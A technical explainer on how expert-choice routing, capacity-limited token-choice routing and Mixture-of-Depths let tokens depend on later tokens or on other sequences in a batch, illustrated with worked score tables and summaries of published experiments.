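# Batch and future-token dependence in expert-choice routing, capacity limits and Mixture-of-Depths

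## What does it mean for a model to rank tokens against one another?

Expert-choice routing and Mixture-of-Depths are two methods for dividing computation unevenly among tokens in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A token is a word or part of a word, and an ordinary transformer does the same amount of work on each one. With either method, parts of the network process only the tokens that score highest within a group, and the other tokens skip those parts. Whether those parts process a given token then depends on which other tokens are in the group. Some of them may come later in the same text, which is a problem when a model writes one token at a time, because the later tokens don't exist yet. Others may come from a text that another user submitted at the same time.

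### How a transformer reads and writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer, or block, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes weights for the positions it can draw on and takes a weighted average of their contents. A feed-forward network then works on each position's vector separately. A residual connection around each part adds the part's output to its input. If h is the vector at some position and f is the computation, the result is h + f(h). This makes the computation easy to skip, because h then passes unchanged to the next layer, which can still use it.

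The model uses the final-layer vector at each position to predict the next token. During training it receives a whole sequence at once and makes all its predictions in a single pass, so position 3 is used to predict token 4 while position 4 is used to predict token 5. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, for example, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The single pass is efficient, but it means that token 4 is already in the input when the model has to predict it. The attention mask keeps the model from using it by setting the weight that each position gives to later positions to zero. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at position 3 therefore depends only on tokens 1, 2 and 3.

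Generation works differently, because the later tokens do not exist yet. The model predicts one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again to predict the next. At each position, attention computes a key, which later positions use to determine how much weight to give that position, and a value, which goes into their weighted average. The program stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The stored keys and values stay correct because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, so token 5 cannot change anything the model computed at position 3.

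Hardware runs efficiently only when it processes many tokens together, so programs group sequences into batches. Raposo and colleagues used 128 sequences per batch, or about 262,000 tokens. A training batch mixes unrelated documents, and a batch on a server may mix requests from different people. Attention works within each sequence, so in an ordinary transformer the rest of the batch doesn't affect a sequence's output, apart from rounding error.

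### Routers and experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called experts, and applies only some of them to each token. This lets the model hold many more parameters without much more computation per token. A small learned layer, the router, scores how strongly each token should go to each expert. The scores form a table with one row per token and one column per expert.

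There are two common ways to read the table. Token-choice routing takes each row separately, comparing the experts' scores for one token and keeping the one or few experts with the highest. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out that this suits models that generate text, since the router chooses each token's experts from that token's representation alone.

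Expert-choice routing goes down the columns. For each expert, it keeps a fixed number of tokens with the highest scores, so tokens compete with tokens. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, introduced the method at Google. (The names are a little misleading. Neither tokens nor experts choose anything; the program sorts the same table in one direction or the other.)

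Ranking down columns gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. Ranking along rows can send many tokens to one expert while others sit idle, and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest. In tests on *OLMoE* (2024), an open mixture-of-experts model, expert choice ran about 20% faster, at 29,400 tokens per second per device against 24,400 for ranking along rows. Expert choice also lets some tokens go to several experts and others to none, which Zhou and colleagues count as an advantage because some tokens need more work than others.

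Mixture-of-Depths reduces the table to one column, because the router gives each token a single score for a whole block, including attention. The top-scoring tokens in the sequence go through the block, and the rest skip it through the residual connection.

### Four tokens, two places

Suppose a block has two places and the program compares the scores of four tokens, which form the selection pool. The first three tokens score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5.

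If the fourth token scores 0.1, the second and third tokens have the two highest scores, 0.8 and 0.5, so they go through the block. If a different word in fourth position scores 0.6, the two highest scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the third token skips the block, even though the token itself, its score and the two tokens before it are the same.

The cutoff, the score that separates selected tokens from the others, moves from between 0.3 and 0.5 in the first case to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the second. The fourth score cannot change whether the first two tokens are selected, because 0.8 is always in the top two and 0.3 never is. It affects only the third token, which is selected if the fourth score is below 0.5 and not if it is above, so the third token's selection gives information about the fourth token. A model in training can learn to exploit such hints about later text, an effect known as future-token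 leakage.

Real pools hold far more than four tokens, so the toy example exaggerates how easily one token displaces another. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains expert-choice models with pools of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and notes that any single token has less influence on the cutoff as the pool grows. The paper puts the cutoff's batch-to-batch spread at roughly 1/√N for a pool of N tokens. That spread is small for large N but never zero, and a whole passage of later text can move the cutoff more than one token can.

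When the model in this example generates text, it has three tokens and must predict the fourth. It must first determine whether the third token goes through the block. Under the rule used in training, that depends on the fourth token's score, which isn't available because the fourth token hasn't been generated yet.

Guessing and correcting later does not solve this. Suppose the program sends the third token through, and the model then produces a fourth token that scores 0.6. Under the full ranking, the third token should have skipped. But the model has already used the processed third token to predict the fourth, and the cache holds keys and values that later layers computed from it. According to *OLMoE*, the main drawback of expert choice is that generation handles a single token per step instead of the whole sequence. If that token is the entire pool, it has no other tokens to be ranked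 against.

The same four scores could also come from two requests that the server happened to put in one batch, with the first three tokens from Alice's request and the fourth from Bob's. Alice's third token goes through the block if Bob's token scores 0.1, but skips it if Bob's token scores 0.6.

This time all four scores exist when the block runs, so the tokens can be ranked, even during generation. But Alice's result no longer depends only on her own text, so she could send the same request twice and get two different answers. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, describe this as a loss of determinism, because once tokens from different inputs compete for room in the same experts, the model gives repeatable results for a whole batch but not for a single sequence.

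### Future dependence and batch dependence

A selector has future dependence if changing later tokens in a sequence can change whether it selects an earlier one. It has batch dependence if changing the other sequences in the batch can change whether it selects a given token. A selector can have either without the other, depending mostly on which tokens are in the pool.

| Selection rule | Future dependence | Batch dependence |
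|---|---|---|
| Top scores across all tokens of all sequences in a batch | yes | yes |
| Top scores within one sequence | yes | no |
| Top scores among tokens at the same position in different sequences | no | yes |
| Each score against a cutoff fixed beforehand | no | no |
| Token choice with no limit on how many tokens an expert accepts | no | no |

In the original form of expert choice, a token competes with later tokens in its own sequence and with tokens from other sequences in the batch. Zhou and colleagues give batch size times sequence length as an example of the number of tokens each expert chooses from. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, object that a token's experts depend on future tokens "in the same sequence or batch".

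Mixture-of-Depths ranks each sequence separately, so a token's selection can depend on later tokens but not on other sequences in the batch. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) proposes a selector in which tokens compete only within their own sequence. It acknowledges that this is non-causal but rejects competition across a batch, partly because that would mix the inputs of unrelated users. *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) also ranks tokens within the sequence. It attributes leakage between tokens to the softmax, which normalises scores against one another, and replaces it with a sigmoid, which transforms each score separately. This removes the dependence introduced by normalisation, but selection still depends on future tokens because the ranking compares each token with later ones.

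A token's routing can also depend on the rest of the batch without depending on future tokens. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work that ranks the current tokens of different sequences against each other, so no token is ranked against later tokens in its own sequence. Zhou and colleagues suggested a similar fix for expert choice but did not test it. They would collect many sequences, put tokens from the same sequence into separate groups, and rank within each group.

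The suggestion needs one more condition, which is left unstated. Suppose Alice's second token shares a group with Bob's first and can therefore decide whether Bob's first is selected. Bob's second token attends to his first, so its score in the next routed layer may change. If Bob's second token shares a group in that layer with Alice's first, Alice's second token has influenced her first through Bob's sequence. Groups that hold the same position from every sequence prevent this.

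To avoid both dependences, a selector has to stop comparing tokens with one another. Sun and colleagues instead compare each score with a cutoff that they estimate from earlier training batches and then keep fixed. In the four-token example, with a cutoff of 0.4, the third token is selected whether the fourth scores 0.1 or 0.6, and whether the fourth is Alice's or Bob's. However, the number of selected tokens now varies, and if the fourth scores 0.6, three tokens qualify for two places.

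A selection rule is causal if it uses only the current token, earlier tokens of its sequence and constants fixed beforehand. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), which routes text through transformer layers in a variable order, states the principle that a router may use only information that will also be available during generation. The literature uses the word "causal" more loosely. Sun and colleagues write in one place that ranking across a batch does not fully restore causality, because the outcome still depends on the batch, and in another that ranking across sequences preserves causality within each sequence. Both statements make sense, but the first requires that selection depend on neither the batch nor future tokens, while the second rules out only dependence on future tokens.

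### Why the attention mask does not help

The attention mask does not prevent this dependence, even though it hides later tokens. In the example, the mask works as intended. The third token scores 0.5 in both versions because the mask keeps information about the fourth token out of the vector the router uses to compute that score.

The causal mask works inside attention, where it sets certain weights to zero. Ranking is a separate step that sorts the finished scores of all positions. The sort uses no attention weights, so the mask can't hide later positions from it. Each token's score depends only on the current and earlier tokens, but its rank also depends on the scores of later tokens. Batch dependence arises in the same way. Attention keeps Alice's and Bob's sequences apart, but a layer that pools the batch then sorts their scores together.

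The sort could also be masked so that each token is compared only with earlier ones, but this is a different rule with a different result. The first two tokens would be selected whatever their scores, because each has fewer than two tokens before it. The third, at 0.5, would be selected as the second-best of three, and the fourth, at 0.6, as the second-best of four. All four would go through a block that has room for two.

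After the first ranking, the scores themselves can also depend on later tokens, despite the mask. The fourth token has affected whether the third token's vector went through the block or skipped it, and the next router computes the third token's score from that vector. The score may be 0.5 in one version and 0.45 in the other, even before the router compares it with other scores. Attention in later layers also carries the difference from position 3 to every position after it. The mask allows this because it only blocks attention to later positions, and position 3 is earlier. In the best models that Raposo and colleagues trained, every other block ranks tokens in this way, so the effect can build up over many blocks.

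## How do expert-choice routing and Mixture-of-Depths choose tokens?

Both methods use a token's score to decide whether to select it, and then multiply the output of the computation by that score. In Mixture-of-Depths, that computation includes attention, so changing which tokens are selected also affects the tokens that remain selected.

### Expert choice step by step

Suppose the pool holds N tokens and the layer has E experts. The router is a matrix with one column of learned numbers per expert. Multiplying a token's vector by it gives E numbers, and a softmax turns these into positive scores that add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues compute the whole table at once:

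S = softmax(X · W)

Here X holds the N token vectors and W is the router. The softmax runs across the experts for one token, so it doesn't use other tokens' scores.

Each expert then gets k places:

k = c · N / E

N/E is each expert's even share of the tokens. The capacity factor c is the average number of experts that process each token. Zhou and colleagues mostly used c = 2 to match GShard, an earlier design that sends every token to its two highest-scoring experts. With c = 2 and 64 experts, a pool of 1,024 tokens gives each expert 1,024 × 2 / 64 = 32 places.

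Expert-choice routing gives each expert the k tokens with the highest scores for that expert. For example, with six tokens, three experts and a capacity factor of c = 1, each expert gets two tokens.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | **0.50** | 0.05 | **0.45** |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.10 | **0.52** | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.60** |
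| 6 | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.30 |

Each expert takes the tokens whose scores are bold in its column. Token 2 goes to two experts and token 3 to none. Token 3's score for expert 1 (0.42) is higher than the score that gets token 6 into expert 2 (0.40), but scores are compared only within a column.

The layer's output for token t is a weighted sum over the experts that received it:

y(t) = Σ z(t,i) · S(t,i) · FFN_i(x(t))

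FFN_i is expert i's feed-forward network, and z(t,i) is 1 if expert i selects token t and 0 otherwise. Token 2's output is 0.50 times expert 1's output plus 0.45 times expert 3's. Token 3's output is zero, so the residual connection passes its vector on unchanged. The formula does not rescale the weights to add up to 1, so a token with few or low-scoring experts gets a smaller update.

If we replace the sixth token with one that scores 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, token 3 takes its place in expert 2 with a score of 0.35. Token 3 now gets an update it did not get before, because a token three positions later changed.

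### Even loads, uneven tokens

Each expert (column) takes exactly k tokens, so all experts do the same amount of work regardless of the scores. The total number of assignments is E · k = c · N, an average of c per token. But the rule doesn't limit how many experts can choose a given token (row). *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that some tokens may reach no expert and others may reach all of them. Puigcerver and colleagues found this to be common in image models. Even with c = 1, when there are as many places as tokens, a token isn't guaranteed a place.

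*Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (Liu, Blondel and colleagues, 2024) describes both token choice and expert choice. Token choice goes through the tokens in order and sends each to its preferred expert if that expert still has room, so an expert can finish with empty places, whereas expert choice fills them all. In a blog post about expert choice, Zhou and colleagues say that token-choice systems reserve two to eight times the calculated capacity to avoid overflow, and that expert choice makes this unnecessary.

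Liu and colleagues also studied the ranking separately from the formula the router uses to compute scores. In their image-recognition tests, whether experts chose tokens or tokens chose experts mattered more than the scoring formula, and expert choice generally beat token choice. All of an image's tokens are available at once, so depending on later tokens is not a problem in that comparison. Sinkhorn, one of the scoring formulas they tried, rescales the score table until every expert's column has the same total over the pool. This makes each token's scores depend on the other tokens before any ranking takes place, even when each token then picks its own experts.

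In a trained language model with 64 experts and c = 2, Zhou and colleagues found that most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% to three or four, and about 3% to more than four. To test whether this variation helps, they capped the number of experts per token. A cap of two lowered the average score on 11 language-understanding tasks from 84.0 to 83.2, while a cap of three left it at 84.0. The 0.8-point drop is at least twice the reported spreads of 0.2 to 0.4, so some tokens seem to benefit from a third expert, but allowing more than three gave no measured gain. A fixed assignment of words to experts, which also spreads the load, scored 81.3, so balance alone does not explain the method's success.

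The cap makes the experts' selections depend on each other. Without it, a change in the scores for expert 1 cannot alter which tokens expert 2 selects. With it, a token that gets a place in expert 1 may have to give up its place in expert 2, which then opens to another token. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the simple sort with an iterative solver for the capped version.

Expert choice reached the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) as GShard in less than half the training steps, and each GShard step took 20% longer. Some of the perplexity gain may come from information about later text, because the implementation ranks past and future tokens together. The fine-tuning results are more reliable evidence, because in those tasks the model sees its whole input and makes a short judgement about it. The largest expert-choice model averaged 92.6 on those tasks, compared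 with 90.3 for GShard.

Zhou and colleagues write that the method "might not immediately apply" to text generation or very small batches. By the formula for k, with 64 experts and c = 2, a pool of 32 tokens gives each expert one place, and a pool of one token gives it 1/32 of a place. For small batches, they suggest taking the highest scores from the whole table instead of from each column, with a cap on how often any expert or token can appear, though they did not test this.

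### The ranking as an optimisation problem

Sun and colleagues describe routing as a choice of the zeros and ones in z. The aim is to collect as much router score as possible without overloading any expert:

maximise Σ z(t,i) · r(t,i) over all tokens t and experts i

subject to Σ z(t,i) = k over the tokens t, for every expert i

Here r(t,i) is the router score before any softmax. (They write the number of experts as G · E, where G is the average number per token, so their k = N/E is the same quantity as c · N/E above.)

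Token choice ideally has a second constraint, that every token gets exactly G experts. Satisfying both constraints is a matching problem, and solving it exactly takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of tokens. Token-choice models therefore enforce the limit per token and only encourage balance across experts, usually with a penalty during training. Expert choice drops the limit per token, and Sun and colleagues consider that limit to have no practical benefit.

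Without that limit, no constraint connects one expert to another, so each column can be solved separately. The solution for each expert is its k highest-scoring tokens, because swapping any chosen token for an omitted one with a higher score would raise the total.

The six-token table shows how much each constraint lowers the total score, taking its entries as the scores to maximise. With both constraints, the best total is 2.99, and token 2 has to go to expert 3 although it scores higher for expert 1. If each token goes to its highest-scoring expert, the total is 3.04, but the experts get three, two and one tokens. Expert choice reaches 3.07 with two tokens per expert.

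A higher total score does not guarantee better predictions, because the model learns the scores. More importantly, the optimization problem treats the pool as an unordered set. It has no term recording that token 3 comes before token 6, so the solution need not follow that order.

### Ranking token–expert pairs

SeqTopK, from *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fixes the total number of assignments but sets no limit per expert. For a sequence of T tokens, ordinary token choice assigns K experts to each token, making T · K assignments. SeqTopK makes the same number but takes the T · K highest token-expert scores across the whole sequence. This is close to the global ranking that Zhou and colleagues suggested for small batches.

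The motive is that tokens differ in how many experts they need. When Wen and colleagues cut the number of experts per token in OLMoE from eight to four or six, the predicted probability of about 60% of tokens barely changed. For some 10 to 15% it changed a great deal. (The paper gives both figures.)

In the six-token table with K = 1, the six highest scores are 0.60, 0.60, 0.52, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.42. Token 3 now gets expert 1, and token 6 gets no expert. The total score rises to 3.09, the highest possible for six assignments, but expert 1 has three tokens and expert 2 has only one.

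Under expert choice, token 3 can lose a place in expert 1 only to another token with a high score for expert 1. Under SeqTopK, a strong pairing later in the sequence can displace an earlier token's pairing with any expert. For example, a sixth token that scores 0.50 for expert 2 would displace token 3's pairing with expert 1, which scores 0.42.

To avoid extremes, Wen and colleagues give each token at least one expert and at most K + 2, so with K = 8 a token can have between one and ten. With K = 1, guaranteeing each token an expert would use the whole budget and reduce the method to ordinary token choice, so the example omits the guarantee. Without the upper limit, tokens in their fine-tuned OLMoE model used between one and 18 experts.

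SeqTopK doesn't guarantee balanced loads across experts. But when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on maths problems, the loads in the layer they examined were slightly more even than with ordinary token choice, and the upper limit made them more even still. SeqTopK needs the scores of the complete sequence, so generation uses an online variant that ranks each new token against earlier ones.

### Who is in the pool?

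Tokens compete only with others in the same pool, and the pool is chosen separately from these formulas. The models that Sun and colleagues trained had 16 routed experts, an average of one expert per token, and sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the number of places for their smallest and largest pools and, for comparison, for a hypothetical chunk of 256 tokens.

| Pool | Tokens in the pool | Places per expert | A token competes with |
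|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 256 | 16 | nearby tokens, before and after it |
| Sequence | 2,048 | 128 | its whole text |
| Batch | 524,288 | 32,768 | its whole text and 255 other sequences |

Selecting tokens within chunks limits how far back a later token can affect earlier ones. If every layer divides the sequence at the same points, the last token of a chunk can affect the first token of that chunk but no token in the previous chunk. Smaller chunks shorten this range, but each token then competes with fewer others, so any one of them is more likely to determine whether it is selected.

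When each expert chooses its tokens from a single sequence, every text must fill the same number of places in every expert. Suppose one expert has become useful mainly for computer code. It still has to process 128 tokens of a poem, and it can process only 128 tokens of a program that might have used more. If the expert chooses from the whole batch instead, it can process fewer tokens from the poem and more from the program. Sun and colleagues compared code with maths problems and found that the larger the training pool, the more the two kinds of text concentrated on different experts.

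Pool size also changes how the places are spread within a text. In the model trained with single-sequence pools, the first token of a text went to about ten experts on average, compared with an average of one across all tokens. In the model with fixed cutoffs, the first token went to about two.

The evidence on whether a larger pool is better is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that the training loss, the average prediction error, fell from 2.874 with a pool of about 2,000 tokens to 2.844 with 8,000 and 2.836 with 64,000. The benefit had levelled off by 512,000 tokens, where the loss was 2.840. Wen and colleagues found that a smaller pool worked better when they fine-tuned OLMoE. Ranking pairs within a sequence gave an average score of 31.5 across five tasks, while ranking them across a batch gave 29.5, even at the evaluation batch size that suited the batch version best. With only two experts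 per token, the gap widened, with scores of 22.0 and 16.2. They argue that texts in a batch differ too much in length and subject to compete fairly, and that the batch size in deployment is unpredictable.

Differences in training and evaluation help reconcile the two results. Sun and colleagues trained from scratch and required each expert to fill a quota of tokens from the pool, which is restrictive when the pool is one short text. SeqTopK has no such quota, so it gains less from a bigger pool. Wen and colleagues also scored finished answers, which, unlike training loss, depend on the make-up of the batch at test time.

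The pool of tokens ranked together isn't always chosen deliberately. Large training runs split a batch across devices, and the simplest implementation ranks only the tokens in one piece. Sun and colleagues wrote their own communication code to rank tokens across all the pieces. Descriptions of the same method can also disagree. Sun and colleagues classify the original expert choice as ranking within a sequence, whereas Zhou and colleagues define N as the number of tokens in the whole input batch. Finding out what a given model's routing depends on therefore requires reading its code.

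### Mixture-of-Depths

Mixture-of-Depths always ranks within one sequence, and its router is simpler. Raposo and colleagues multiply each token's vector by one learned vector w, which gives a single number:

r(i) = w · x(i)

A softmax would be pointless here, because with only one option its result is always 1. The cutoff is a percentile of the scores in the sequence. If C of the S tokens may pass through the block, the cutoff P is the percentile at 1 − C/S. For 256 places and 2,048 tokens that is the 87.5th percentile. The block's output is

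x(i) + r(i) · f(i) if r(i) > P

x(i) if r(i) < P

where f(i) is what the block's attention and feed-forward network compute for token i. The score therefore has two jobs. It decides whether the token goes through the block, and it scales the change that the block makes.

The scaling allows the router to learn. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the prediction error. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the router can't learn from the ranking alone. With multiplication by r(i), a slightly higher score makes the block's contribution slightly larger. If that contribution reduces the error, training raises the score. Only tokens that pass through the block provide this signal. Raposo and colleagues also tried multiplying the skipped tokens by their scores, but found this unnecessary.

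Mixture-of-Depths ranks tokens instead of deding separately for each one whether it takes the block or the shortcut, because the score can then express how important the block is for a token compared with the others. Ranking also fixes the amount of work in advance. Exactly C tokens go through the block, so the hardware can reserve the right amount of memory before the tokens are selected. The reduction in work is especially large for attention, because its main computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. With an eighth of the tokens, comparing every position with every other takes 1/64 of the work.

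Raposo and colleagues tried capacities from 12.5% to 95% of the sequence, with routing in every block or in every other block. In the best setting, 256 of 2,048 tokens went through every other block, and all tokens went through the blocks in between. Larger and smaller capacities both did worse. Routing in every other block was crucial, which suggests that a token can do without one block if it goes through another soon afterwards.

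### What the 2024 experiments found

The main experiments were isoFLOP comparisons, which vary model size while giving every model the same total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for training. Raposo and colleagues used three budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, and models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters.

With equal training compute, the best Mixture-of-Depths models improved on the best ordinary transformers by up to 1.5% on the training objective. A Mixture-of-Depths model could also match the ordinary transformer with as little as about half the computation per forward pass. One model with 220 million parameters did slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size and ran each training step more than 60% faster. Each step needed less computation, so the model could train for more steps on the same compute budget.

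The largest gains came from using the computation saved by skipping to add parameters, preferably as more layers, rather than to reduce the total computation per pass. At each compute budget, the best Mixture-of-Depths model used as much computation per pass as the best ordinary transformer. These 2024 results are from a single group and cover small models.

As a control, Raposo and colleagues replaced the router scores with random numbers and kept everything else, including the ranking. This model did drastically worse than both the learned version and the ordinary transformer, so it matters which tokens skip. The control can't show why, because random scores neither identify the tokens that need more work nor carry information about later text, and a learned router might benefit from doing either. The better evidence against a large role for leakage from later text is that the models lost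 little when a small predictor replaced the ranking during sampling.

### A skipped token also disappears from attention

In an expert-choice layer, whether an expert selects a token directly affects only that token's output, because each expert processes its tokens separately. The difference reaches other positions only at the next attention step. In Mixture-of-Depths, the routed block includes attention. A token that skips the block gets no update and supplies no key or value, so later tokens cannot attend to it in that block.

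This lets a later token change the output of an earlier one that keeps its place. Suppose again that four tokens compete for two places, and that the first three score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If the fourth scores 0.1, the second and third go through the block, and the third can attend to the second. If the fourth scores 0.6, the third and fourth go through, and the third can attend only to itself. The third token's output therefore depends on the fourth token's score, even though the model uses that output to predict the fourth token.

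To tell whether later tokens have affected a token, one therefore has to check both whether it goes through the block and which earlier tokens go through with it.

A skipped token's vector continues along the residual connection, and other tokens can attend to it again in the next full block. But the router uses one number to decide both whether the token needs more processing and whether later tokens will need to attend to it. A name near the start of a story may be easy to process but still worth keeping available to later tokens. Raposo and colleagues suggest separating the two decisions, so that a token could supply a key and value without receiving an update, or the reverse, but they did not build this version.

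## When does a capacity limit let one token displace another?

In token-choice routing, each token picks its experts from its own row of scores, so no comparison between tokens is needed as long as every expert can accept all the tokens that pick it. Many training systems limit how many tokens each expert can accept. When more tokens pick an expert than its limit allows, the program has to reject some of them, so whether the expert processes one token can depend on which other tokens picked it.

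### How large is an expert's buffer?

The limit comes from the hardware. Programs usually run all the experts in a layer as one batched matrix multiplication, which requires the same number of tokens for each expert. Google's TPU chips also need that number before the program starts, and so before the router has assigned any tokens. The program therefore reserves a fixed-size buffer for each expert. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), which sends each token to a single expert, calculates the buffer size as in expert choice, by multiplying each expert's even share of the tokens by a capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens and 64 experts, the even share is 16 tokens, and a factor of 1.25 raises that to 20 places. If the router sends 23 tokens to one expert, three overflow. If it sends only 12, the program fills the other eight places with zeros, and the hardware still does the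 arithmetic on them.

The same capacity factor can mean different things in different papers. Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, also multiply by the number of experts per token, so a factor of 1 always gives each expert room for exactly an even share of the assignments. Fedus and colleagues leave that number out, so a model with two experts per token needs a factor of 2 for the same buffer, and a factor of 1.25 leaves room for only 62.5% of the assignments.

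### What happens to a token that overflows?

In the six-token table, tokens 1, 2 and 3 score highest for expert 1, tokens 4 and 6 for expert 2, and token 5 for expert 3. With one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1, each expert has two places. Tokens 1 and 2 fill expert 1, so token 3 overflows, even though expert 3 has an empty place.

Token 3 stays in the sequence and skips only the expert layer, through the residual connection. Attention then processes it as usual, and the next router may send it to an expert with room. The model still predicts the token after it, and that prediction still counts toward the training loss. A capacity factor of 1.5 would give each expert three places and make room for token 3, but the layer would then have nine places for six tokens.

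A token routed to several experts can lose one and keep the rest. In *GShard* (2020), Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues call a token overflowed only if both of its experts are full. If just one is full, the token gets a smaller update, because the algorithm sets the two weights beforehand and doesn't rescale the one that remains.

### First come, first served

The pseudocode that Fedus and colleagues published goes down the list of tokens and keeps a running count for each expert. A token keeps its place if the count is still below the capacity when the program reaches it. (If the count starts at one, as running totals normally do, the comparison as printed leaves one place per expert unused. This changes how many tokens fit, but not their order.)

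Within one sequence, this rule is causal. Whether token 3 gets a place depends on its own choice and on how many earlier tokens chose the same expert. If we replace token 6 with a token that scores 0.55 for expert 1, the new token overflows because the expert is already full. It can't displace token 2, even though token 2 scored only 0.50.

This holds only if the capacity is constant. Suppose a program calculates it from the length of each text, again with 64 experts and a factor of 1.25. An expert then has 20 places in a text of 1,024 tokens, but 10 in a text of 512. The fifteenth token to pick that expert gets a place in the long text but not in the short one, so whether the expert processes it depends on how much text follows. Training on sequences of a fixed length avoids this.

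Sequences in the same batch can still affect each other. The pseudocode flattens the sequences on each processor core into one list before counting. If Alice's text comes first and Bob's second, all of Alice's tokens go ahead of Bob's first token. Her last token can take a place from his first, but nothing Bob writes can affect Alice. If the program swaps the two rows, Alice can lose places to Bob instead.

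A program could also interleave the rows, counting everyone's first token, then everyone's second, and so on. Alice's and Bob's tokens could then displace each other, but each token could displace only tokens at the same position or later, so routing would still not depend on future tokens.

### First choices before second choices

The order of placement also matters when each token has two experts, because one token's second choice could be placed before another token's first. Lepikhin and colleagues' GShard algorithm places all first choices before any second choice. It divides the batch into groups of S tokens and gives each group 2S/E places at each of the E experts. One loop places the group's first choices, then a second loop starts again from the first token and places second choices in whatever room is left.

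In a group of three tokens and three experts, each expert has two places. Token 1's first choice is expert 2 and its second is expert 1. Token 2's first choice is expert 1. If token 3's first choice is expert 3, then expert 1 has one place left after the first loop, and token 1 can take it. If token 3's first choice is expert 1, that expert is full before the second loop begins, and token 1 loses its second expert because of token 3, which comes two positions later.

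Later tokens still can't displace first choices, because the first loop is first come, first served. Second choices also depend on a random draw. A token passes the draw with a probability of twice its second expert's share of the two weights, so a share of 0.1 gives a 20% chance. The example assumes that token 1 passes.

Lepikhin and colleagues built translation models with these layers in both the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and the decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder has the whole sentence available, so a later word can displace an earlier one there without harm. The decoder learns to predict each word of the translation from the words before it, so if a word loses its second expert to a later word, that loss can hint at what comes next.

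Placing both choices of each token before moving on to the next would make the rule causal, but an early token's weak second choice could then take a place from a later token's first choice.

### Highest score first

Riquelme and colleagues worked on image recognition, where the tokens are patches of an image. Their default rule also went through the batch row by row, so an image's position in the batch, which was random, helped determine which of its patches overflowed.

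Their alternative, Batch Prioritized Routing, gives each token a priority equal to its highest router score. It sorts all the tokens from all the images in the batch by priority and fills the buffers in that order, still placing first choices before second choices. This rule gives a different result for the six tokens when the new token 6 scores 0.55 for expert 1. Tokens 1 and 6 have the two highest priorities among those routed to expert 1, so token 2 overflows.

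This looks like expert choice, but only tokens that picked an expert compete for it. Their scores affect which ones it accepts only if it can't fit them all. Otherwise, every order gives the same result.

The order in which tokens are assigned matters a great deal when capacity is low. Riquelme and colleagues found that score order kept a large model competitive with an ordinary one while processing only 15–30% of the tokens, whereas row order did far worse at low capacity. They trained the model with row order and switched to score order only afterwards. A model can often drop background patches with little loss, but row order discards patches more or less at random.

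For image recognition, the only drawback of prioritizing tokens by score is batch dependence, because an image has no later text to leak. In a left-to-right language model, score order also lets a later token displace an earlier one. Some training systems for large mixture-of-experts models still use it. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), on training at the trillion-parameter scale, keeps the tokens with the highest affinity for an expert when too many are routed to it. *X-MoE* (2025) describes keeping each expert's top tokens by weight, up to a limit for each worker. It also describes a running count in token order, which by itself would be first come, first served, so the actual priority depends on whether the program sorts the tokens before counting them.

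### Can the program send overflow elsewhere?

When some experts overflow while others have empty places, a router can send the extra tokens to their next-best experts. Fedus and colleagues tried this method and called it No-Token-Left-Behind. It first routes all tokens to their first-choice experts, then sends those that overflow to their second-choice experts, and can repeat this step until almost every token has a place.

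Rerouting makes the otherwise causal rule depend on later tokens. In the six-token example, token 3 overflows expert 1, and its next choice is expert 2. But tokens 4 and 6 have already filled expert 2, so token 3 goes to expert 3. If token 6 had preferred expert 3, token 3 would have gone to expert 2.

Rerouting hasn't improved quality either. Fedus and colleagues found no benefit, and suspected that sending a token to a different expert breaks an association the network has learned. *CIPHER-MoE* reports that dropping the extra assignments worked better than rerouting them, even though rerouting applied more computation. It offers a similar explanation, that rerouted tokens change the mix of text on which an expert specialises.

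The table shows how the rules compare when an expert is full and its capacity is fixed beforehand.

| How the program fills a buffer | Can later tokens in the sequence displace a token? | Can other sequences displace it? |
|---|---|---|
| First come, one sequence per buffer | no | no |
| First come, batch flattened row by row | no | yes, those in earlier rows |
| First choices before second choices | yes, from its second choice | yes, if they share its group |
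| Highest score first | yes | yes, if they share its pool |
| First come, then rerouting | yes, from its rerouted place | yes, if they share the buffer |
| No capacity limit | no | no |

### Changing the capacity after training

The capacity factor is a program setting, not part of the model's weights, so it can differ between training and evaluation. A larger factor at evaluation lets in tokens that would have overflowed in training, and a smaller one saves computation. Either change can alter the output for the same text.

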